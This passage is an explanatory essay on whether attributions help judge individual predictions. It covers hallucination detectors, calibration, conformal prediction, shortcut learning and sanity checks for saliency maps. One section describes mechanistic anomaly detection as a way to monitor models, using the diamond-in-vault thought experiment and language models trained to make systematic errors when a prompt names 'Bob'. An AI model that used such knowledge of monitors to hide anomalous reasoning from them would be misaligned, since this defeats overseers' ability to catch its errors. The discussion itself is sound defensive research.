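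This graph takes less computation to build than an attribution graph, because the model calculates the attention scores anyway. The scores show where the model took information from, but not how that information affected the output. CHARM therefore tests whether the structure of a computation helps detect mistakes, without estimating the effects of its parts.

Frasca and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat for answers and summaries based on documents, and Mistral-7B-instruct for the other three tasks. The table gives AUROC for the better of two versions of CHARM and the best of three activation probes, each a logistic regression on the model's activations at one layer.

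| Task | Token probabilities | Best activation probe | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document (NQ) | 0.498 | 0.730 | 0.748 |
| News summaries (CNN) | 0.544 | 0.713 | 0.754 |
| Facts about films (Movies) | 0.586 | 0.770 | 0.803 |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoBias) | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.778 |
| Mathematics (Math) | 0.545 | 0.781 | 0.808 |

Token probabilities are little better than chance on most of these tasks, so the model's internal computation contains information about mistakes that those probabilities lack. However, a simple probe can recover most of that information. CHARM beats the best probe by 1.2 to 4.1 points. On the news summaries, where CHARM's lead over the probe is largest, another simple method came within one point of CHARM by comparing the model's attention to the document with its attention to its own text.

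Frasca and colleagues also trained CHARM without the connections. Its AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.708 on the news summaries and from 0.817 to 0.806 on mathematics. For mathematics, they used a slightly better version of CHARM than the one in the table. The structure of the computation evidently matters more when the answer should depend on a document, which makes sense because whether such an answer is right depends largely on where its information came from.

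Neither kind of detector transfers well. When Frasca and colleagues trained CHARM on document questions and tested it on summaries, its AUROC was 0.641, and in the other direction it was 0.655. An activation probe scored 0.634 and 0.638. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, SAPLMA easily beat both uncertainty measures on familiar questions but lost to both on TriviaQA. Ye and Durrett's calibrators failed in the same way on unfamiliar questions. A trained detector seems to be the better choice when labelled examples of the task are available, and uncertainty in the output seems safer when they aren't.

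A probe takes almost no compute to run, while an attribution graph requires transcoders for the particular model and a separate computation for every answer. The graph would be worth the extra work if it helped catch mistakes that a probe on the same model missed. Researchers could test this by giving two detectors the activations and only one of them the graph, as suggested for the retina network.

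### Comparing a computation with trusted ones

All of these detectors need examples of mistakes, which are hard to collect for rare or dangerous failures. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't need such examples. Researchers would collect outputs they trust and explain how the model's internal computation produces them. They would then flag any new output that this explanation doesn't cover.

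The Center illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security camera will show, and in the trusted data the camera shows the diamond because it is in the vault. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The model may still predict that the camera will show a diamond, but for a different reason. A detector that compared the reasons behind the predictions could flag this difference, which someone looking only at the prediction would miss.

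Attributions are an obvious way to approximate such an explanation, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* (2024). The researchers used language models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They trained detectors on trusted examples, then tested whether the detectors could pick out anomalous examples. Some detectors used estimates of how much each internal component affected the output, and others only measured how unusual the activations were.

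The detectors worked very well on many of the tasks, but the ones that used attributions did not consistently beat the ones that used only activations. This is disappointing for the proposal, although the problem may be more with these particular attributions than with the idea, because estimated effects fall far short of the full explanation the Center had in mind. Detection also worked better when the researchers examined a whole batch of outputs together, which a person judging a single answer can't do.

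Even a perfect anomaly detector wouldn't fully settle her question, because an answer can be right for an unusual reason, for instance when the question itself is unusual. The method also can't catch a mistake produced for the same reasons as some of the trusted answers. If those include cases in which a familiar name suppressed a refusal and the model guessed correctly, then the answer with the invented Karpathy paper would look normal.

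### Detection without understanding

A trained detector such as CHARM and an attribution graph may start from the same measurements, but the detector gives a user a number, while the graph gives her a reason for the model's answer. She can use the number if somebody has measured how often answers with similar numbers are correct, even if neither she nor the detector's developers know why the model went wrong. She can check the reason against what she knows, and it may apply in situations that no one has tested. To get it, someone has to label the features, follow the graph's edges and confirm the result by changing the model.

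HalluSAE falls in between. A developer can look at the feature linked to the year 1993 and understand one way the model fails, but the detector combines 100 features, and Chen and colleagues singled out only four as clean examples. When an answer's high score comes from the other 96, the user learns no more about the reason for it than they would from any probe.

Understanding how a model produced a single answer can still help a reader judge it, if that understanding suggests a specific check. The graph for the Karpathy question shows that the model recognised the name and may not have recalled a paper, so a reader who has seen the graph would look the paper up. She could have done that without the graph, in far less time than it takes to build one. The graph is more useful to a developer, because the mechanism applies to every question about a familiar name, and changing the model could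 prevent many invented answers at once.

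## The case for relying on measured error rates instead

Some critics of explanations think a doctor should decide whether to act on a network's diagnosis by looking at evidence of how often such diagnoses are right. They think knowing which features the network used is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify acting on it. Similarly, a reader who looks up a paper that a chatbot credited to Karpathy can find out whether the answer is right without learning how the model produced it.

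### Results before reasons

A medical treatment can work without anyone knowing why, and a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that it will work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without being sure of its mechanism. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they had a theory of why this would stop the cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

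Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a general version of this position called computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is a reliable process, one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a doctor can't follow how a program calculates chemotherapy doses, but she can have four kinds of evidence that the program is reliable: tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that its results don't depend on arbitrary modelling choices, a record of success or failure in earlier use, and the judgement of experts.

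Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem. If a second program produces a heatmap to explain the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap, and the second program may be just as hard to follow. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't rule out explanations, because researchers can test a heatmap by its results too, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the side markers on X-rays. A reliabilist should accept an attribution method that passes enough of these tests. Durán and Jongsma seem undecided about transparency. Their abstract presents reliability as an alternative to it, but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they acknowledge that their commentators worried in particular about reliability as an alternative.

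A justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm gives a premature baby a 20% risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. If missing an infection is ten times as bad as treating a healthy baby, the expected harm is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ from waiting and $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ from treating, so the doctor should treat. If it is only three times as bad, the expected harm from waiting falls to 0.6, so waiting is better. This calculation uses the error rate, which a heatmap can't replace.

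Critics of this kind still find a use for explanations. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of a talk on the subject by Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies machine learning in health care, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The people who maintain a system can do this without requiring a doctor to judge one patient's result from a heatmap.

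### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also distrusts explanations added to a finished network. If an explanation matched the network everywhere, we could use it in place of the network. If it matches only 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a given prediction is in the other 10%. Rudin draws a different conclusion from this, that high-stakes decisions should rest on models simple enough to be their own explanation.

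Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that a computer learned from data, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

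COMPAS and the short list were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The short list is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one mistake. A judge can also easily see that the list ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

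Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of arrests. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data, and the team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data. She thinks researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image networks without losing accuracy. But she grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images, so the retina specialist can't yet count on having a model as simple as a list of three rules.

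Even a readable model needs a measured error rate. Anyone can see why Rudin's list predicts that a 19-year-old man will be arrested, but the reason is the same for every man of his age, including those who are not arrested. Another of Rudin's examples is a points system that adds points for previous arrests and for youth, subtracts one for being 40 or older, and converts the total into a risk of arrest within three years, from 11.9% for the lowest score to 95.3% for the highest. A judge can see how the system reached its figure, but someone still has to check that figure against how many people with that score were arrested.

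Rudin proposes that the law should forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Applying such a law would require measuring the error rates of both models.

### From an error rate to a single prediction

An overall accuracy of 95% is one figure for all patients, so people who rely on measured error rates need ways to adjust it to the individual case. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number. Developers choose the number that makes the correct labels of held-out examples as probable as possible. When there are only two labels, this never changes how predictions rank by confidence, so a wrong prediction that ranked above a correct one still does. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can also be small even when the gap is large in one range of confidences. For high-risk uses,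 Guo and colleagues suggest also measuring the gap in the worst range, which is called the maximum calibration error.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Averaging their probabilities gives a confidence score that falls when they disagree. If five networks give a label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, while a user with only the first network would see 0.9. Five networks need five times the computing of one, and ensembles were among the scores that did not consistently beat softmax confidence on medical images.

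The trust score, from Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compares the input with labelled examples:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{d(x, H_{\text{other}})}{d(x, H_{\text{predicted}})}$$

Here $H_{\text{predicted}}$ is the set of training examples with the predicted label, $H_{\text{other}}$ is the set for the closest other label, and $d$ is the distance from the input $x$ to the nearest example in the set. Before measuring, the program can discard a chosen fraction of each set, starting with the examples that have the fewest close neighbours, since these may be mistakes or unusual cases. Suppose the network grades a retina as mild. If the nearest mild example is 2 away and the nearest healthy one is 1 away, the score is 0.5, which is a warning. If the nearest example with any other grade were instead 6 away, the score would be 3.

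Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, which picks the most likely label for each input. But even the best possible classifier can be wrong. If 60% of retinas that look a certain way have mild disease and 40% have moderate disease, it grades them all as mild and is wrong about 40% of them.

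On five small standard datasets, the trust score consistently separated correct from incorrect predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, it helped little or not at all. Jiang and colleagues call the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, essentially negative. A retina photograph has far more pixels than any of these images, so the trust score may not help the specialist much.

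Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, use a related score for text called conformity. At each layer of the network, they find the 75 training examples most similar to the input, and they calculate what share belongs to the predicted class. A prediction scores high only if the training data support it at every layer. The score is easy to understand but, like an ABC score, it isn't the probability that the prediction is right.

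### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal prediction, the framework from which conformity comes, does provide a guarantee. Instead of one label, it gives the user a set of labels that will contain the correct one with a chosen probability, for example 90%. For the retina network it could work like this:

1. Take 99 held-out photographs that specialists have graded. For each, subtract the probability that the network gives to the correct grade from 1. A high result means that the correct grade surprised the network.
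2. Sort the 99 results from low to high and note the 90th. Call it $q$.
3. For a new photograph, calculate the same quantity for every possible grade, and include each grade for which it is no higher than $q$.

If $q$ is 0.7, the set contains every grade with a probability of at least 0.3. A retina with probabilities of 0.55 for mild, 0.35 for moderate and 0.10 for severe gets the set {mild, moderate}.

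The proof is short. Suppose the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, so that nothing distinguishes it except that nobody has graded it yet. Rank all 100 by how much the correct grade surprises the network. Ties aside, the new photograph is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. Its correct grade is in the set whenever it has one of the first 90, so

$$P(\text{correct grade is in the set}) \geq 0.9$$

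The proof doesn't assume that the network is any good. A poor network just produces larger sets.

However, the 90% is an average over patients, and over the possible choices of the 99 photographs. Suppose 80% of retinas are easy to grade and 20% are hard. If the sets contain the correct grade for 97% of the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones, the average is $0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.62 = 0.90$. A specialist looking at a hard retina has a 62% guarantee at best, and she hasn't been told this. A program could even satisfy the 90% guarantee while ignoring the photographs, by listing every grade for a random nine patients in ten and none for the tenth, but its sets would be useless.

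The guarantee also applies only to the average over all patients, so the error rate can be higher for the sets she is most likely to act on. Out of 1,000 patients, 500 might get a set with a single grade and 500 a set with several. If 425 of the single grades are correct and 475 of the larger sets contain the correct grade, the guarantee holds because 900 sets contain the correct grade. But if she accepts the network's answer whenever it gives a single grade, she will be wrong for 15% of those patients.

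Developers can improve on this by repeating the procedure for separate groups, such as each clinic or each type of camera, which gives each group its own guarantee. They can't do this for an individual patient, because each patient's photograph is unique. The specialist always has to use the error rate of some group of similar cases, and that rate depends on which group she chooses. The network might be right about 95% of all photographs, 90% of those from one camera and 75% of those from that camera in patients with cataracts. The narrowest group resembles her patient most but contains the fewest cases. If the network was right about 18 out of 20, its true accuracy in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

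This is a gap in the argument from reliability. *From understanding to justifying*, a 2024 paper that applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors as long as an algorithm is reliable overall. That is reasonable when choosing an algorithm, but the specialist has already chosen one and wants to know whether this prediction is one of the errors. The question is still under discussion. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) use retinal imaging to ask what attitude a clinician may properly hold towards an output for an individual patient. Reading an attribution doesn't close the gap. "The network relied on lesions" places the prediction in another group of cases, and it supports a degree of trust only if somebody has measured how often the network is right in that group.

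### Scores for language models

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 use several of these ideas for language models. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, temperature scaling and conformal prediction work as they do for any classifier. Free text is harder because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Researchers can sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ in meaning. This measure is the semantic entropy that Chen and colleagues compared with their detector. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence, or train it to do so more accurately.

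Developers can also adapt conformal prediction to long answers. A program splits each answer into separate claims, gives each claim a confidence score and deletes those below a cut-off. Developers choose the cut-off using answers that people have already checked, so that every remaining claim is true in 90% of those answers. The user gets a shorter answer and sometimes none at all. The guarantee again depends on her questions resembling those used to choose the cut-off, which is hard to ensure because people ask chatbots about almost anything.

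### A shortcut in the test data

All of these tools use labelled examples to estimate what to expect of new ones. Guo and colleagues state the underlying assumption that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. If the network relies on a shortcut that is present in all three, every tool will indicate that the network is reliable.

Suppose a network classifies photographs of retinas as diseased or healthy. Most of the diseased retinas in its data come from a clinic that prints a stamp in the corner of its photographs, and the network has learned to call a retina diseased if there is a stamp and healthy if there isn't. This rule is right for 95% of the validation photographs. At the hospital that buys the network, stamps have nothing to do with disease, and the rule is right 50% of the time.

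| | Validation photographs | Photographs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| Confidence after temperature scaling | 95% | 95% |
| Conformal sets that contain the correct label (target 90%) | 95% | 50% |
| Agreement among five networks that all learned the stamp | complete | complete |

The conformal sets fail because the network gives the correct label a low probability in only 5% of validation photographs. The 90% cut-off therefore admits only the label that the stamp indicates, and at the hospital that label is wrong half the time. The trust score will probably fail too if it measures distance in the network's internal representation, because that representation encodes only the stamp. Keeping only the confident predictions doesn't help, because every prediction has the same confidence.

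Wallace and colleagues found something similar in real data. SNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs. A model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictory sentences often used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", so a model can do well by looking for them. Wallace and colleagues removed one word at a time and measured the fall in conformity, which is the prediction's support from the training data. Whenever "nobody" appeared in a contradictory sentence, removing it caused the largest fall, so the support for these predictions depended more on the shortcut than on any other word.

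This is the best reply to the argument from reliability, and it shows where the comparison with aspirin fails. Aspirin acts on much the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a network may depend on a stamp that only one clinic uses. An attribution that highlighted the stamp would give the specialist good reason to disbelieve the 95% figure, but it would not provide a better one.

### Testing where the model will be used

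Sceptics answer that the developers measured the wrong error rate, and that the hospital should test the network on its own patients before relying on it. Detecting a failure as bad as the one in the example doesn't take much data. If a specialist grades 20 local photographs, a network that is 95% accurate has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting six or more wrong, while one that is only guessing will get six or more wrong about 98% of the time. The hospital would discover the problem in an afternoon, without computing any attributions or knowing that the stamp exists.

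Durán and Jongsma accept that a system's reliability depends on where it is used. They cite Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A hospital also has to repeat its test of a network's error rate, because a new camera or a different mix of patients can change that rate even if the network stays the same.

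A local test can miss a failure that affects few patients. Suppose 4% of the hospital's photographs come from a new camera, and the network is right about half of those and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 93.2%. In a test on 200 photographs, about eight would come from the new camera, and the network would make about 14 mistakes instead of the 10 expected at 95% accuracy. That difference could easily be chance. Testing the new camera separately would reveal the problem, but somebody has to think of doing so. Rudin cites a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on pictures from mobile machines. She believes an explanation would have exposed this at once, but that is too confident, since Lapuschkin and colleagues looked at heatmaps for every class and still missed the padding around the aeroplanes. Once someone notices the word, though,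 the hospital knows to measure the error rate for portable machines separately.

The test also has to match the decision the network will be used for. In a well-known case, a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put them in danger, even if the network had passed a test on that hospital's records, because the records only show what happened under the old policy. To find out how the new policy affects patients, the hospital would need a trial that compares outcomes with and without the network. Doctors who know how asthma patients are treated should look at the model before the trial begins.

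## Does the attribution show what the model relied on?

A specialist who rejects a grade because the map highlights a clinic's stamp assumes that the network used the stamp. If the map is wrong about that, she loses her reason for rejecting the grade. Anyone who reads an attribution as a list of reasons needs it to be faithful, although a calibrator like Ye and Durrett's can work without faithful attributions.

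Researchers can't directly observe what a network relied on, so they test attributions indirectly. They alter the network or the input and see how this affects the map, or they plant a fault and see whether it shows up in the map. LIME also has a built-in check that other methods lack. Researchers can measure how closely its formula matches the classifier on the altered copies of the input.

### Scrambling the network

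A map that explains a network's predictions ought to change if someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. After each stage, they recomputed the map for the same picture and compared it with the original map.

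Replacing the trained weights with random ones greatly changed the maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, a method that uses one of the network's last layers to find which regions mattered. It hardly changed the map from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after they had scrambled several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels by importance also stayed similar if they ignored the signs of the attributions. When they included the signs, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

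This happens because integrated gradients with a black baseline multiply each pixel's average slope by its brightness. Suppose four pixels have brightnesses of 0, 0, 1 and 0.8, and slopes of 0.5, −0.3, −0.4 and 0.2. Their attributions are 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.16. Scrambling the network might change the slopes to −0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, which gives attributions of 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.24. The signs have flipped, but both maps still highlight the two bright pixels, the third more strongly than the fourth. A heatmap that shows only the size of each attribution, without its sign, would look almost the same for both networks.

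In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Their integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit in the picture, and the researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate one. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

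Lesions in the retina photograph have sharp edges, so a map that highlights them may partly reflect the photograph itself. The attributions' signs, which were positive around each lesion and negative inside, are better evidence about the network, so the specialist should see a map that shows the signs.

### What the scrambling test can't settle

Later work found that a method can fail the test without being unfaithful. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a map of a trained network should highlight the digit and a map of an untrained network may well do the same. The similarity between the two maps therefore doesn't count against the method.

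Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another, each picture showed a digit with an added rectangle or circle. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for a network trained to name the shape and the digit for a network trained to name the digit. The evidence consists of example maps, which are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

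A method can also pass a randomization check without being faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that maps of random noise get nearly the best possible score even though they ignore the network. This happens because two unrelated noise patterns have almost nothing in common. They also explain why a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the top layers are scrambled. For example, if the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the later layers can't use it, whatever their weights are, so a faithful map will give the lake little credit before and after the scrambling.

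Binder and colleagues compared the scrambling test with one that blurs the most highlighted parts of a picture and measures the effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on the scrambling test but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients on the blurring test. Some of these researchers helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on which method one prefers. The way researchers scramble the weights may also matter, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), although Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two kinds of random numbers.

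The scrambling test is therefore a poor way to rank methods. But it still shows that a person can't tell by looking at a map whether the network behind it has learned anything, which is the test's most useful result for the specialist.

### Small changes to the input

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) kept the network fixed and searched for changes to a picture, too small for a person to notice, that would keep the predicted label but alter the attribution map as much as possible, for example by moving the centre of the highlighted area. They tested 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly, and smaller pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. Three attribution methods, plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, could all give very different maps for two pictures that looked identical and had the same label.

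The two maps can differ and both be right. Let $F$ be the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$. At (1, 0.99), integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give all the credit to $x_1$. At (0.99, 1), they give it all to $x_2$. The output is 1 in both cases, and each attribution correctly identifies the input that determined it. But neither input was indispensable, because the output would still have been 0.99 without the larger one. Similarly, a retina might have two lesions, either of which would be enough for the grade. The map may highlight one of them, and a second photograph of the same eye may produce a map that highlights the other. A specialist who concludes that the network overlooked a lesion could easily be mistaken.

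Ghorbani and colleagues searched for the worst possible change, whereas ordinary differences between photographs are not chosen to disrupt the map. Their experiment shows that a map can change completely while the label stays the same, but not how often that happens in practice. To find out, a hospital would have to photograph the same eyes twice. People can also make attributions misleading on purpose by altering the input or the model.

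Some methods don't even need a change in the input. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, show two different maps that LIME produced for the same photograph and the same network, because LIME removes patches at random. They propose computing the map for many slightly noisy copies of the input and testing which features are important in most of them. Suppose a feature's typical score (its median over all such copies) is really below the chosen threshold. Each copy then has at most a 50% chance of a score above the threshold, so the chance that all of ten copies have one is at most

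$$0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

If all ten mark a feature as important, it very probably is important by this method's standards. The resulting map marks some features as significantly important, some as significantly unimportant and the rest as undecided, so it shows uncertainty that a single heatmap leaves out. This protects the user from highlights that are due to chance, but not from a method that consistently highlights the wrong features.

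### Methods that disagree about one prediction

Gevaert and colleagues note that each attribution method gives a different explanation of the same prediction. If integrated gradients highlights a lesion and LIME highlights a blood vessel, a specialist needs to know which to believe.

An obvious check is to remove the highlighted features and see how the output changes. A widely used test called deletion masks the most highlighted pixels first and measures how quickly the score for the predicted label falls. Another test removes random groups of pixels and checks whether the fall in the score matches the sum of their attributions. Gevaert and colleagues applied tests like these to many methods on eight datasets. The tests seemed to measure different things, and a method that did well on one dataset didn't necessarily do well on another. DeepSHAP, which has a strong theoretical basis, didn't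 always beat methods that need less computation.

A removal test can disagree with a sound attribution. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, each feature gets a credit of 3, but removing either one lowers the output from 6 to 0. The attribution divides the output between the features, while the test measures how much is lost without one of them. Both are reasonable measures of importance, but a user who wants to know what would happen without a feature should use the removal test.

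Removing pixels also creates pictures unlike any in the training data, and the network may respond to the black patch itself. Gevaert and colleagues therefore never masked more than 15% of a picture in the deletion test. Other researchers have retrained the network on masked pictures, but the retrained network may rely on different features, so its behaviour is weak evidence about the original.

Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. Several methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so they can all show the same outline from the image even if the model didn't rely on it.

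### Faults that researchers planted

If researchers build a fault into a network, they know what a good attribution should reveal. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used four kinds of fault to test fifteen attribution methods. Most of the tests used a network that distinguished birds from dogs. The researchers compared attribution maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, which gives identical images a score of 1.

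Researchers trained a network on images in which they had pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. The attribution maps gave credit to the background, as they should have, and their similarity to a reference map was between 0.78 and 0.98. But the researchers built each reference map partly from the method's own attributions for the background without an animal, so a high score also reflects the method's consistency with itself. Against a simpler reference that gave equal credit to the whole background and none to the animal, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two scored below 0.08, including one that had scored 0.98 on the first comparison.

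The researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. They then compared the attribution map for a wrongly labelled picture with the map for the same picture from a network trained with the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods, so a person would probably not notice the fault from the maps. The maps may still have been faithful, because a network that has memorised the label "dog" for a picture of a bird may well use the bird to recognise the picture, and a map can only show which parts of the picture the network used.

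Influence functions, a different technique that estimates how much each training example affected the network's predictions, did better on this fault. When the researchers used them to rank the training pictures from most to least suspicious, finding a given wrong label took checking 11% of the pictures on average, whereas checking in random order would take about half.

Guided backpropagation and several related methods gave almost the same maps after researchers replaced the weights of the network's upper layers with random numbers.

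**Out-of-distribution inputs.** The researchers computed attribution maps for pictures of clothing, using a network trained on clothing and others trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet photographs. For integrated gradients, the maps from the other networks had a visual similarity of 0.67 to 0.70 to those from the clothing network, but the correlations between their pixel rankings were within 0.003 of zero. A program could therefore tell these maps apart much more easily than a person could, but it would need a map from a network trained on that kind of input for comparison, and a user with an unfamiliar input doesn't have one.

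Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells networks for recognising dog breeds. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and the attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the network was ready to sell. They firmly rejected a network trained on random labels, a network with a scrambled top layer, and a network tested on breeds absent from its training data. They said they based their ratings of these networks on the predicted labels, and rarely mentioned the attributions.

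That isn't surprising, since these networks named the wrong breeds and the participants could see the dogs. The fourth faulty network had learned to recognise each breed by its background. It presumably named the right breeds for the pictures in the study, which had the same backgrounds, so only the attributions could reveal the problem. The average ratings for this network and for a sound one were:

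| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Relies on the background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture. Participants rated the faulty network much lower than the sound one when they saw SmoothGrad or the plain gradient, but slightly higher when they saw integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions. This slightly overstates the problem for SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, although some participants would have sold the faulty network even with those methods.

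Like these participants, the specialist can judge the image herself, so she will notice an obviously wrong grade without a map. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on the predicted label in a field they don't know. Their participants also judged only whether the network was good enough to sell, not whether any single prediction was right.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

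Adebayo and colleagues knew that the network used the background, so they could compare each map with a reference that marked the background as important. A user who doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such reference. She has to notice an odd highlight among the others and work out what it means.

Some shortcuts are hard to notice in an attribution map. A network that distinguished the COVIDx X-rays by their sharpness would respond to fine detail all over the image, including the lungs, so its map might look like that of a network that had found signs of disease. Even a shortcut in a specific part of the image can go unnoticed, as the filling around the aeroplanes did.

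False alarms are a problem too. Participants who saw integrated gradients rated the sound network, which had no planted fault, only 2.81 on average. If maps of good networks often look strange, a specialist will waste a lot of time investigating every strange highlight, or learn to ignore them and miss the real shortcuts.

A fair test would show people attribution maps from networks with and without shortcuts, give no hint of what the shortcuts might be, and count both misses and false alarms. It should include shortcuts such as blur, which have no location. Planting a visible shortcut and checking whether the map highlights it is a much easier test, and success on it is little evidence that maps help users find shortcuts they don't expect.

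### The same attribution for different behaviour

The tests so far leave open whether a better choice of method would solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, for one common use of attributions, no method in a large class can be relied on. The class contains every method that is complete and linear:

- *Complete* means, as before, that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output, if there are many baseline inputs).
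- *Linear* means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Do their attributions show how the model behaves near the input, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output?

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, as a black image nearly always does. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear functions further away, as ordinary neural networks are.

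One feature is enough to see the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider three models whose output is 0 at the baseline and whose slope may change at 0.5:

| Model | Slope from 0 to 0.5 | Slope above 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 for all three models, because each model's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. But a small increase in the feature from its input value raises the output of model A, lowers that of model B and has no effect on model C. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell which model she has. An attribution of zero can also mislead. If the output's slope is 2 until the feature reaches 0.5 and −2 after that, the output returns to 0 at the input, so the attribution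 is zero even though the output is very sensitive to the feature.

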